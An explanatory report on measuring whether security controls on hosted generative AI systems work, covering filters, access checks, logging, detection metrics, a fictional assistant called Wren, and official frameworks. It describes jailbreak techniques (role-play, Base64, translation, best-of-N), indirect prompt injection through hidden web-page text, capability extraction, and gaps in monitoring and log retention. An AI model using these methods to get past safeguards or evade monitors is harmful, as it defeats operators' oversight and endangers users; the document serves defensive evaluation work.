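# Measuring whether security controls on generative AI systems work

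## Security controls on a generative model and the events that test them

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or code resembling the material on which its developer trained it. Most people who use a large model don't have a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to a model running on an operator's machines, through a chat page or an API (an interface by which one program calls another). Because every request passes through the operator's equipment, the operator can place security controls between the customer and the model. A security control is a technical or organisational measure intended to prevent, detect or limit an attack. It is tested when somebody tries something the operator wants to stop, and the attempt either achieves its goal or fails.

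### One request, from key to watermark

Suppose an employee of a small company asks a hosted assistant to summarise a supplier's web page. The company's software sends the request with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. The first control is access control, in which the operator's server checks that the key is valid and that the account may use the requested model. This check is meant to stop strangers with stolen keys and paying customers who try to use models or files they don't have permission for. Most operators also cap the number of requests, which hardly affects this employee but hinders anyone who wants millions of answers to train a rival model, an attack called capability extraction or adversarial distillation. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list query limits as a defence in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks and defences from the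 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but warn that determined attackers with money can get round them.

The next control is an input filter, often a second model that classifies incoming text as acceptable or unacceptable before the main model processes it. It mainly targets jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get an answer the model should refuse. The user may wrap the request in a role-play, encode it in a format such as Base64, or translate it into a language that the developer's safety training barely covered.

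A supplier's web page may contain invisible text that instructs any AI system reading the page to send a company's files elsewhere, even though the employee using the system typed no such instruction. This is prompt injection. (NIST calls it *indirect* prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" to cover hostile instructions typed by the user as well.) It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably distinguish them. Operators filter outside material for instructions, mark it as untrusted, or restrict what the model can do after reading it.

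The model itself is also a control, since its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. After the model writes an answer, an output filter checks it for forbidden content and leaks. A leak might be the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions to the assistant) or a phone number from the training data. One simple check compares the answer with the system prompt phrase by phrase.

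A log records what each account sent and how each control responded. The operator can use it to notice a pattern across many requests, ban an account or repair a weakness, but the log does not block anything itself. Elastic, which sells log-analysis software, supplies ready-made rules for Amazon's hosted model service. One of them raises an alert when a single user tries several times to use models that the account is not allowed to use.

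Last, the operator may attach a provenance mark to the output, either a watermark inside the content or content credentials, which are signed data about where a file came from. The mark is meant to make it harder to pass off generated material as something else. It offers little protection against people who try to remove it, and Vassilev and colleagues report that no watermarking technique is robust in all circumstances. Provenance checks can also protect the data an operator downloads. A dataset's publisher can release a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash to check whether the contents have been altered.

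### The classes of attack

The 2025 NIST catalogue sorts attacks on generative systems by what the attacker wants to damage or obtain:

- **Availability:** the attacker disrupts the service for other people, for instance by planting an instruction that sends the model off on a long, pointless task.
- **Integrity:** the attacker makes the system work against its purpose, as when a planted page causes a false summary.
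- **Privacy:** the attacker obtains restricted information, whether about the training data, the model's internals or the documents it can reach.
- **Misuse:** the attacker gets round restrictions on what the system may produce. Jailbreaks belong here.

Supply-chain attacks, such as the release of a pre-trained model with a hidden flaw, form a separate class. The same technique can belong to several classes. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, list prompt injection under all four attacker goals. A total count of prompt injections therefore combines nuisances with thefts, and a record is more useful if it includes the attacker's goal as well as the method.

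The catalogue also sorts attackers by what they control, which affects which attacks an operator can count. The operator's log records the queries an attacker sends, but it does not show when someone buys a web domain that a public dataset links to and replaces the page with poisoned material.

A count of security events should also include conventional intrusions. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a survey of twelve attack types by Japan's AI Safety Institute, excludes the theft of a model through a vulnerability in a network device, because the thief doesn't interfere with the model's training, inputs or outputs. That boundary is sensible for a survey of AI-specific attacks, but an operator who used it for a security report would leave out the theft of the whole model.

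These classes will change in the next edition. NIST (2026) issued a draft of it in November and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft includes a new index of attacks on agents (systems in which a model calls tools and acts on the results).

### What NIST asks operators to measure

The request that operators put numbers on all this comes from a different NIST document. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in the profile for generative AI numbered AI 600-1, sets out a long list of suggested actions. Action MS-2.7-004 is one sentence. It tells organisations to "identify metrics that reflect the effectiveness of security measures" and gives seven examples, which the profile leaves undefined at that point. In plain terms they come to roughly this:

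| Item in the action | Plain meaning | One event |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | The recorded origin and history of data | A training file fails to match its publisher's fingerprint |
| Unauthorised access attempts | Tries at using an account, model or file without permission | A stranger submits a revoked key |
| Inference | Working out a secret from what a system gives away | An outsider establishes that a patient's record was in the training data |
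| Bypass | Getting a model or filter to do what it should refuse or block | A request in Base64 obtains an answer that the plain wording does not |
| Extraction | Drawing a model's capabilities or data out through its answers | An account collects outputs in bulk to train a copy |
| Penetrations | Intrusions that got past the protections | An intruder reads files on the operator's server |
| Provenance verification | Checking the origin of content or of a component | A detector looks for a watermark in an image |

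In AI engineering, "inference" usually means running a model, but it has an older meaning in computer security. The internet glossary RFC 2828, in a table that the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) hosts, uses it for reaching sensitive data indirectly, by reasoning from the by-products of communication. The most likely meaning here is close to the older one, because elsewhere in the same group of actions NIST names membership inference, the attack in the table's example, as something to test for. "Penetrations" is easier to interpret because RFC 2828 defines a near equivalent, "intrusion", as gaining access to sensitive data by circumventing a system's protections.

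The seven items mix attempts, successes, kinds of attack and a control. Unauthorised access attempts include failures, while penetrations are successes. Bypass and extraction are kinds of attack, and could refer to attempts or successes. Provenance verification is itself a control. NIST gives no formula for any of the items and no threshold for a good enough result. These omissions are understandable because the parent document, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, is voluntary, serves every sector and is now under revision, and a single threshold would not suit both a hospital and a game studio. But two operators can both follow the action faithfully and still publish numbers that are not comparable.

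### Attempts and successes

Much of the confusion starts with the word "attack". The security standard ISO/IEC 27000:2018, as the storage-industry association SNIA reproduces it, defines an attack as an *attempt* to destroy, steal or gain unauthorised access to something, among other harms. On that definition a thousand attacks may have done no damage whatever. For measurement it helps to split attempts by outcome:

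attempts = blocked attempts + detected successes + undetected successes

(A few attempts also fail by themselves. An attacker may get a forbidden answer that is useless, or extract a credit-card number that the model made up. They belong in a group of their own, and the example below leaves them out.)

The operator sees the first two groups on the right-hand side but, by definition, not the last, so the total is also unknown. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 attempts in March and 2,000 in April. The two versions of April below would look identical on the operator's chart of blocks.

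| | March | April, weaker filter | April, stronger filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,250 | 4,000 | 2,100 |
| Blocked | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Successes, detected or not | 250 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Share blocked | 80% | 50% | 95% |

In one version, attackers succeed eight times as often as in March, and in the other their successes fall by more than half. A drop in blocks is just as hard to interpret. The attackers may have lost interest, or they may have found wording that the filter doesn't recognise, in which case the count fell because the control failed. The number of detected successes is also ambiguous, since it can rise when attackers do better or when the operator gets better at detecting them.

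There is a further problem with the 2,000. Some of those blocked requests probably came from people who were doing nothing wrong.

### Four cells and three rates

An evaluator can count both kinds of error by classifying each request by whether it was an attack and whether the control flagged it. Suppose 10,000 requests reach a filter and 100 of them are attacks.

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
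| **Flagged** | 90 (true positives) | 198 (false positives) | 288 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 (false negatives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,712 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that are attacks, here 90 out of 288, or about 31%. Although the filter catches 90% of attacks, more than two thirds of the alerts an analyst has to read are false alarms. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so it can fall sharply when attacks become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same.

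Overall accuracy, the share of all requests that the filter sorts correctly, is misleading here. This filter sorts 9,792 of 10,000 requests correctly, or 97.9%, but one that never flagged anything would score 99%.

In live operation, the operator does not have a completed table. Staff can review the 288 flags and sort them into 90 attacks and 198 harmless requests, which gives the precision directly. This also gives a good approximation to the false-positive rate, because nearly all traffic is harmless. But the flags alone cannot give the true-positive rate, which is what most people mean when they ask whether a filter works. Calculating it requires knowing that the filter missed 10 attacks, and those are among the 9,712 unflagged requests that nobody had reason to open.

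An attack that the input filter misses can still fail, because the model may refuse it or the output filter may catch the response. Two controls that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if they fail independently of each other. Vassilev and colleagues caution that filters built from language models may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard. A strange encoding that confuses one may well confuse the other. It is therefore safer to make a four-cell table for each control and another for the whole chain.

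NIST asks for these same four cells in the neighbouring action on provenance checks, MS-2.7-005. The tester first has to define "positive". For a watermark detector, it usually means that the image carries the mark. For a signature check, one team may call a valid signature positive while another calls a forgery positive, in which case the first team's false positives are the second team's false negatives.

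### Time to detect and time to contain

Many attacks last for days and do harm throughout, but the table treats an attack as a single moment. An attack's duration consists of the *time to detect*, from its start to its discovery, and the *time to contain*, from discovery until the attacker can no longer continue.

Suppose a thief starts using a stolen key at nine on Monday morning and sends 200 requests an hour. An analyst notices at three on Wednesday afternoon, and the operator revokes the key at half past four. The time to detect is 54 hours and the time to contain is an hour and a half. The thief got 10,800 answers before anyone noticed and another 300 afterwards. Halving the time to detect would have prevented 5,400 answers, while halving the time to contain would have prevented only 150. If a monitor detected an attack at once but the repair took a week, reducing the time to contain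 would matter more, so it is useful to report the two intervals separately.

Time to detect and time to contain both need defined start and end points. Time to detect might start at the first attempt or the first success, and it might end when software raises an alert or when a person reads it, which may be much later on a weekend. The end point for time to contain depends on what the operator wants to contain. Banning an account stops one jailbreaker within minutes, but the same prompt still works for everyone else until someone fixes the weakness. After a data leak, containment stops further loss but cannot recover data that has already leaked.

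Average time to detect can make an improvement in detection look like a decline, because it covers only the attacks that the operator has found. Suppose an operator discovers three attacks in a quarter, after two, four and six hours, for an average of four hours. Better monitoring then finds a fourth that had been running for sixty days, and the average jumps to 363 hours. A median, published with the longest case and the number of cases, is harder to misread.

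Early detection is also technically hard. Vassilev and colleagues describe recognising that a model is under attack as an open challenge, and cite Florian Tramèr's proof that detecting inputs crafted to fool a classifier is equivalent to building a classifier that such inputs cannot fool. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents also warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and NIST plans to adapt its incident-response and logging guidance accordingly. If an operator's analysts check alerts once an hour, they will usually find a ten-minute attack in the logs only after it has finished.

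## Choosing what to measure and defining it exactly

Operators usually have plenty of security data before they decide what they want to learn from it. In *Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 1*, Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024) advise leaving out any number that doesn't directly show how a control performs or track a material risk, though they accept that it is natural to start with whatever data is available. The guide (NIST SP 800-55) covers information security in general. In one of its examples, an organisation mainly wants to keep a public website available. The average daily number of port scans (probes for open connections) might be accurate but have no bearing on that concern. Similarly, a count of blocked requests doesn't show an operator what got through.

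Wren is a fictional hosted assistant that writes text and code, and its figures are invented to illustrate these choices. It receives 10 million requests a day from 500,000 accounts, in about 2 million sessions (a session is one continuous conversation). Its input filter blocks about 12,000 requests a day. Reviewers read a sample of the blocked requests and find that 15% are attacks and the rest are harmless.

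### From a claim to a person who acts

The safest order is to begin with a claim about the control and come to the data late:

1. State the claim. "Wren is safe from jailbreaks" is too vague to test. "Published jailbreaks obtain working malware from Wren in fewer than 5% of sessions" could turn out to be false, so it is worth testing.
2. Name the attacker the control should stop. The claim above concerns a customer who copies jailbreaks from the web. A paid team that spends a month inventing new ones might succeed in most sessions without contradicting it.
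3. Describe the event that would count against the claim. Here it is a session in which the customer receives malware that works. If the model agrees to help and then writes broken code, the session doesn't count. The description has to settle such cases before anyone sees the results. One event is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but a claim about a percentage fails only when there are too many.
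4. Choose the unit of count, which may be a request, a session, an account or a campaign.
5. Choose the denominator, the total by which to divide the count. It should contain every case in which the event could have happened and no others.
6. Find a data source that can contain the event. Wren's log of blocked requests cannot, because a successful jailbreak is one that nothing blocked. For this claim, staff have to run test sessions themselves.
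7. Set the threshold for action before collecting the data. Otherwise it is easy to look at a bad result and decide that it was acceptable all along. (A target can also tempt staff to improve the figure instead of the control.)
8. Name the person who acts when the figure crosses the threshold, and give that person the authority to do it.

A measure has little use unless someone fixes the problems it reveals, so the last step is to assign that work. *Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 2* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) makes the chief information officer responsible for assigning it to specific people with authority and resources. It also recommends giving each person as few measures as possible, so that they have time to deal with the results.

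### Four kinds of measure

SP 800-55 sorts measures into four kinds. The examples for Wren are invented.

| Kind | What it covers | Example for Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Whether a control is in place | Percentage of requests that pass through the input filter |
| Effectiveness | Whether the control achieves its purpose | Percentage of test jailbreak sessions that obtain working malware |
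| Efficiency | How quickly a control gives useful feedback and staff deal with the problem | Median hours from the first misuse of a stolen key to its revocation |
| Impact | What security does for, or costs, the organisation's mission | Monthly refunds and staff hours that result from stolen keys |

"Efficiency" here means timeliness, although in ordinary speech it would suggest value for money. Costs belong mostly under impact.

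Schroeder and colleagues use the word "measure" only for numbers that keep their meaning outside the assessment that produced them. A rating of "level 3" doesn't qualify, because the 3 is shorthand for a set of qualities. By that standard, a supplier's "security score" of 87 isn't a measure unless the supplier explains what the number counts.

Implementation measures are the easiest to collect, but a programme can score perfectly on them while its controls fail. Suppose Wren's operator reports that all requests pass through the filter, all filter servers run the current version and all reviewers have completed their training. If the filter barely recognises attacks written in Portuguese, an attacker can get past it by translating a jailbreak into Portuguese. All three figures would stay at 100%, because none of them measures how the filter responds to attacks.

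Coverage still matters, because it limits what a control can achieve. If the filter catches 90% of the attacks that reach it but only 80% of traffic passes through it, it catches 72% of all attacks, assuming that attacks are spread evenly. That share will probably fall once attackers find the unprotected route. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest that a new programme concentrate on implementation first and move on to effectiveness, efficiency and impact as it largely meets its goals. A programme may never move on, however, because its first set of charts already looks complete.

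Effectiveness measures also need careful definition. The guide's own example is a five-year chart of the percentage of security incidents caused by improperly configured access controls. That percentage would fall if the organisation fixed its access controls, but also if they stayed as bad as ever and phishing incidents doubled. The number of access-control incidents per system at risk would distinguish the two cases.

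Operators have to write their own measures. The current edition of the guide, from 2024, dropped the appendix of candidate measures that the 2008 edition contained, and neither edition was written for generative models.

### The same incident in four units

Suppose over one week one person opens 50 accounts on Wren and uses a script to send 20,000 requests for malware in 2,000 sessions. The safeguards stop 19,000 of the requests. The other 1,000 produce working code and are spread across 800 sessions and 45 accounts.

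| Unit | Total | Obtained nothing | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 20,000 | 19,000 | 95% |
| Session | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Account | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Campaign | 1 | 0 | 0% |

All four percentages are correct. The operator's press office would presumably prefer the first.

The request is the right unit for evaluating the filter, because the filter decides on each request separately. It also suits questions about workload, such as how many alerts reviewers must read. It is a poor unit for counting attackers. In an ordinary week Wren blocks about 12,600 attack requests (15% of 84,000), and this one person's script would raise the total to 31,600. A reader of the chart might conclude that attacks on Wren had more than doubled, even though one person caused the entire increase.

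A session is a better unit to count when an attack takes several turns or when people rephrase a request after a refusal. Someone who fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth try has obtained the malware, so the session counts as one success.

Accounts are the natural unit of measurement for controls that act on accounts, such as bans and usage limits, and for stolen credentials, where each account may belong to a different victim. They are less useful when people can easily open new accounts, because banning 50 accounts may delay only one person for a few hours.

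The campaign is often the best unit for measuring harm. Someone copying a model's capabilities cares about how many answers they collect in total, and little about whether those came through one account or a thousand. But operators don't observe campaigns directly. Analysts have to infer which accounts belong together from shared payment cards, network addresses or wording, and a stricter linking rule will split one campaign into several. A count of campaigns should come with the linking rule, and any change in the rule should appear on the chart as a break in the series.

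The choice of denominator can change the result even more than the choice of unit. The 1,000 successful requests are 5% of this person's attempts, but only about 0.0014% of the 70 million requests that Wren received that week. The operator could therefore announce that more than 99.99% of requests produced no malware, though nearly all of them came from people who never asked for malware. Total traffic is a reasonable denominator for tracking how often harm occurs as the service grows, but it is almost useless for measuring how well the safeguards resist an attack.

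### What the control costs everyone else

A filter that blocks every request stops every jailbreak, but it also blocks every legitimate request. Evaluations should therefore report any measure of protection alongside a measure of how much the control hinders legitimate users.

Suppose Wren's engineers make the filter more sensitive, so that it catches 95% of test attacks instead of 90%. If the share of harmless requests it blocks also rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, it will block about 50,000 of them a day instead of about 10,000. The change may be worthwhile if the filter is meant to stop instructions for building a weapon but not if it is meant to stop mild profanity, and someone who sees only the share of attacks caught will approve it in both cases.

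The side effects to measure depend on the control. For access checks, the measure is the number of legitimate customers who cannot log in, and for limits on use, it is the number of ordinary customers who reach the limit. Faster containment may lead staff to suspend more innocent accounts, and a stricter provenance check may reject more genuine files. Some side effects affect everyone, such as the delay that an extra filter adds to each answer.

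It also matters whether errors are counted by request or by account. Ten thousand wrongly blocked requests might be a single annoyance for each of 10,000 people, or they might all fall on 200 accounts at security companies and hospitals, whose normal work resembles what the filter is meant to block. The overall rate would be 0.1% either way, but the people using those 200 accounts would find Wren nearly unusable.

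"False-positive rate" is a risky label unless the formula comes with it, because competent people could use it for very different figures. Wren's rate is about 0.1% when measured as the share of harmless requests that were wrongly flagged. Schroeder and colleagues define the term as the share of positive reports that were wrong, and by that definition Wren's rate is 85%.

### A full specification for Wren

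Schroeder and colleagues recommend documenting every measure in a standard form, so that different people can repeat it and get comparable results. Their suggested fields include the goal, scope, formula, target, data source, timing and the people responsible. The invented specification below adds fields for the attacker, the event, the unit being counted, the denominator and the paired measure.

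| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | WREN-BYPASS-01 |
| Claim | Published jailbreaks obtain working malware from Wren in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| Attacker | A paying customer with one account who copies jailbreaks from the web and has no special tools |
| Scope | Text requests in English and Spanish, through the chat page or the API; excludes prompt injection and stolen accounts |
| Kind of measure | Effectiveness |
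| Event that counts against the claim | The customer receives code that achieves the stated goal when a reviewer runs it on an isolated machine |
| Unit of count | One session, with one goal, one jailbreak and at most ten requests |
| Sample | 400 sessions a week: 40 goals, each paired with 10 jailbreaks that staff draw at random from those published in the previous 90 days |
| Denominator | All 400 sessions, including any that the filter blocks at the first request; staff rerun sessions that an outage interrupts |
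| Formula | Successful sessions ÷ 400 × 100 |
| Data source | The test software's log, which staff check against Wren's own request log |
| Timing | Weekly, on days that the filter team doesn't know in advance |
| Threshold for action | 0–12 successes: no action. 13–19: run another 400 sessions within two days. 20 or more: tighten the filter or switch off the affected feature within 24 hours |
| Who collects the data | The testing team, which doesn't run the filter |
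| Who acts | The head of safeguards, who can change the filter without further approval |
| Who receives the result | The chief information security officer |
| Paired measure | WREN-COST-01: percentage of harmless requests that the filter blocks; upper limit 0.15% |
| Form of the report | "9 of 400 sessions (2.3%); 0.10% of harmless requests blocked" |

The gap between 12 successes and 20, which is exactly 5% of 400, allows for luck. If Wren's true rate were 5% and the sessions were independent, fewer than one week in twenty would have 12 or fewer successes, so such a result is fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. Many sessions share a goal or a jailbreak, though, so they aren't fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker.

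For the paired measure, reviewers read 600 of the roughly 84,000 requests that the filter blocks in a week. If 510 of the 600 are harmless, about 71,400 of all the blocked requests are too, which is 0.10% of the week's 70 million requests. The upper limit of 0.15% allows about 15,000 wrongly blocked requests a day. If tightening the filter would push wrongful blocks above that limit, the head of safeguards has to find another remedy, such as switching off the feature for new accounts.

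Separating the testers from the filter team follows the guide's advice that, where possible, different people should collect the data and own it. A small company without enough staff for that could at least have somebody from another team judge the results.

The specification in the table also shows readers what the claim doesn't cover. The claim is about single sessions, so it doesn't measure how likely a customer is to succeed after trying all week, and it doesn't cover Portuguese. Readers couldn't see either gap if the operator had published only "2.3%".

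### What official frameworks ask for

By late 2026, several official frameworks called for developers to secure their models and show that they had done so, but the frameworks were much less exact about the numbers needed to show this.

NIST's most relevant project is a set of control overlays, each a selection of security controls from its large catalogue, SP 800-53, adapted to one kind of system. NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans an overlay for generative assistants, but the documents on the project's page at the time of the change were a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for *predictive* AI from January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) proposed to publish the first drafts by the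 third fiscal quarter, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

That outline gives some idea of how precise the overlays will be. Control SA-15(01) covers quality metrics, which can include benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack. Organisations shouldn't deploy a model that fails to meet the metrics, but these are "organization-defined", so an operator could satisfy the control with the specification above or with a far weaker one. The overlays are also optional, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them. Nobody disputes that something more specific is needed. NIST acknowledges on its *AI Research* page, updated in August 2026, that existing frameworks cannot comprehensively address model extraction, membership inference and similar attacks.

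Developers of general-purpose AI can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that they may choose another way, and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers. The code's chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) applies to the most advanced models. It requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" against unauthorised release, access and theft, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals. Developers have to argue that their security is adequate, and a well-specified measure would be useful evidence.

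International standards also let organisations choose their own measures. ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, for AI management, require an organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, and how, but don't set a target success rate. ETSI, a European standards body, issued baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025 as TS 104 223. They include logging and monitoring, which produce the raw data for a measure but don't define one.

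The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The rule applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the act as broadly similar to the California and New York laws except for this audit, which neither of the others requires.

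The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Each developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it uses third parties to assess whether its mitigations work. The act's provisions on frameworks and audits don't prescribe a security metric, so an auditor could find that a developer had followed its framework without learning what share of attacks its safeguards stop. In SP 800-55's terms, a finding that the developer followed its framework is mostly an implementation finding. But the act gives developers a reason to define their numbers carefully, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk,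 with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Illinois also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a count of these reports would be a poor measure of security because unauthorised access to a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a rival stole the weights of a leading model and no further harm followed, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

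A developer can also meet a reporting deadline despite detecting the incident late. The EU code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. Illinois allows 72 hours after a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer that takes six months to notice a reportable theft and reports it the next day has met the deadline.

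## Collecting the events and estimating how many were missed

An operator that discovers an attack six months late can work out when it began only if logs from that time still exist and contain the right fields. Most other measures also depend on old records. For example, an operator can't count attacks by account if its logs don't record which account sent each request, so it makes sense to choose the log's fields and the measures together. Even a complete log doesn't identify the attacks that every control missed, so the operator also needs a way to estimate how many there were.

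### What to record for each request

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is a useful starting list of fields to record. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software keeps of its own operation. A span is the record of one operation, such as a call to a model. The table compares the fields that security measures need with the conventions as they stood in April 2026.

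| Field | What the operator can work out from it | Counterpart in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time to detect and time to contain | Start and end of the span |
| Account | Number of accounts that attack, or that a filter wrongly blocks | None in the list for a model call |
| API key | Misuse of one stolen key on an account that has several | None in that list |
| Model version | Whether bypasses rose or fell after an update | Model requested and model that answered |
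| Filter scores | How many requests a different threshold would have flagged | None in that list |
| Decision | Requests blocked, flagged or allowed | No dedicated field |
| Tool calls | What an agent did after reading a hostile page | Tool name and call identifier; arguments and results only if switched on |
| Session link | Attempts that succeed after several refusals | Conversation identifier, where the software has one |

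The conventions are still in development. According to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the project has moved them to a separate repository, so the details may have changed.

The two model fields matter because a customer can request a model by a general name and get a response from a specific version. In the conventions' example, the customer requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". If the log held only the general name, a rise in bypasses after an unannounced update would look like a change in the attackers.

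The log should contain the filter's score for every request, including those it allowed. Suppose Wren's filter scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. Engineers can use April's scores to calculate how many of that month's requests a threshold of 0.7 would have blocked, which they couldn't do if the log recorded only "blocked" or "allowed". The log should also include the filter's version, because a retrained filter may give the same request a different score.

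The conventions' error field can't replace a decision field, because a model that refuses a request has still completed its call normally. Microsoft's own version of the software addresses this by adding a separate record for each filter evaluation. Each record is nested under the model or tool call that the filter protects, and one call can have several records, so an evaluator can assess each filter separately.

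By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts, answers and the operator's instructions to the model, because they are sensitive and often large. Where volume or privacy is a concern in live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text in a separate system with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the log. If an operator stores no text at all, the log might show that an assistant sent an email after reading a supplier's web page, but not that the email contained the company's accounts.

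Many monitoring systems save money by keeping only a random fraction of their records. If Wren kept 1% of requests, staff could still estimate the total number of blocks by multiplying the recorded number by 100. But they could almost never reconstruct a ten-request jailbreak, because all ten requests would have to be among those kept. An operator that has to sample should keep or drop whole sessions.

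### What the operator cannot see

Operators delete most text after a fixed period, so staff who rely on the remaining text can underestimate how long an attack went undetected. The error is largest for the attacks that took longest to detect. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. If an operator with a 30-day limit discovers an attack that began 60 days earlier, the text from the first 30 days is gone, and staff who rely on what remains will record a time to detect of 30 days instead of 60.

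Different parts of a record can also expire at different times. When someone violates Anthropic's usage policy, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the safety-classification scores for up to seven. After three years, staff could still count the classifiers' flags, but they could no longer reread the conversations to check whether the flags were right or to apply a new definition of a violation.

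Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the operator doesn't store their text. Anthropic still keeps its classifiers' results for these customers, and it makes exceptions for text it needs to keep to meet legal duties or combat misuse. But some attacks are hard to recognise from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work, and each looks fairly innocent by itself. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for a stricter rule, in force since 9 June 2026. To use its most capable models, including Mythos 5 and Fable 5, customers must accept 30 days of retention even if they have zero retention for everything else.

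OpenAI is trying to avoid that trade-off. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI planned to start rolling it out in September 2026, along with a technical white paper. An operator can count such signals but can't easily check them without the underlying text, so it would need the customer's help to find out how many of its alerts were false.

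A model's developer cannot see traffic that goes through a cloud reseller. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service but does not give those companies access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were briefly an exception. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers who wanted either model had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs. AWS's *Data retention* now labels that sharing mode "legacy", and where a provider requires human review, AWS staff carry it out.

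These rules can cause sudden changes in the amount of detected abuse that have nothing to do with attackers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers in one of its programmes keep zero retention until the end of 2026, after which AWS will retain their traffic for up to 30 days and scan it for abuse. If detected abuse rises in January 2027, the new rule alone may explain the increase.

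Resale also splits the record of a campaign across companies. Suppose the person with 50 accounts from the previous section opens 20 of them directly with Wren's operator and 15 through each of two resellers. Unless the three companies pool their records, none of them sees more than 20 of the accounts. Anyone who publishes a count should therefore state what share of traffic and which channels it covers.

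### What NIST found about monitoring

People who monitor AI systems say these obstacles are widespread. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) collects complaints and open questions that practitioners and researchers raised in three workshops, the largest with 157 attendees, and in 87 papers. The report is good evidence that a problem exists, but it doesn't estimate how common each problem is, and its literature review stops at June 2025.

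A recurring complaint was that each party sees only part of the system. A model's developer may not know what an application does with the answers, and the application's owner can't look inside the model. Companies often can't share logs with each other, because the logs may contain personal data that they can't legally share without consent, or because they have promised business customers not to share them. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, since timestamps and details of activity can be enough to identify someone. Employees create another gap when they use AI services for work through personal accounts. If a developer publishes a model's weights, there may be no central party to monitor the model's use.

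Logs can be hard to assemble even inside one organisation. A request may pass through a gateway, a filter, a model and several tools on different machines, each with its own log. Rao and colleagues discuss this fragmented logging under reliability of service, but it also affects counts of security events. If the logs share no identifier, an analyst can't tell whether a filter's alert and a suspicious tool call belong to the same attack.

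In live systems, ground truth (labels known to be correct) is often late, expensive or unavailable. For a filter, the missing labels are mostly those for requests it didn't flag.

Workshop participants also said that many organisations don't monitor for violations of their terms of service, such as the use of adapted models to generate child sexual abuse material. If an organisation doesn't look for violations, its report of none is not evidence that none occurred. Public incident databases can't make up for this lack of monitoring, because each has its own criteria and participants thought incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage. One participant complained that people who monitor AI systems ignore the uncertainty in their results.

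### Rare attacks and false alarms

Staff can at least read the alerts they have, but when attacks are rare, almost all of those alerts will be false. Suppose Wren's operator adds a monitor that looks only for requests for help with biological weapons, and that alerts reviewers without blocking anything. Of the day's 10 million requests, 100 (1 in 100,000) ask for such help. The monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

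- Real alerts: 90% of 100 = 90
- False alerts: 0.1% of 9,999,900 = about 10,000
- Precision: 90 ÷ 10,090 = about 0.9%

The monitor wrongly flags only 1 harmless request in 1,000, but there are 100,000 times as many requests as attacks, so more than 99 alerts in 100 are false. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 42 people working eight hours a day.

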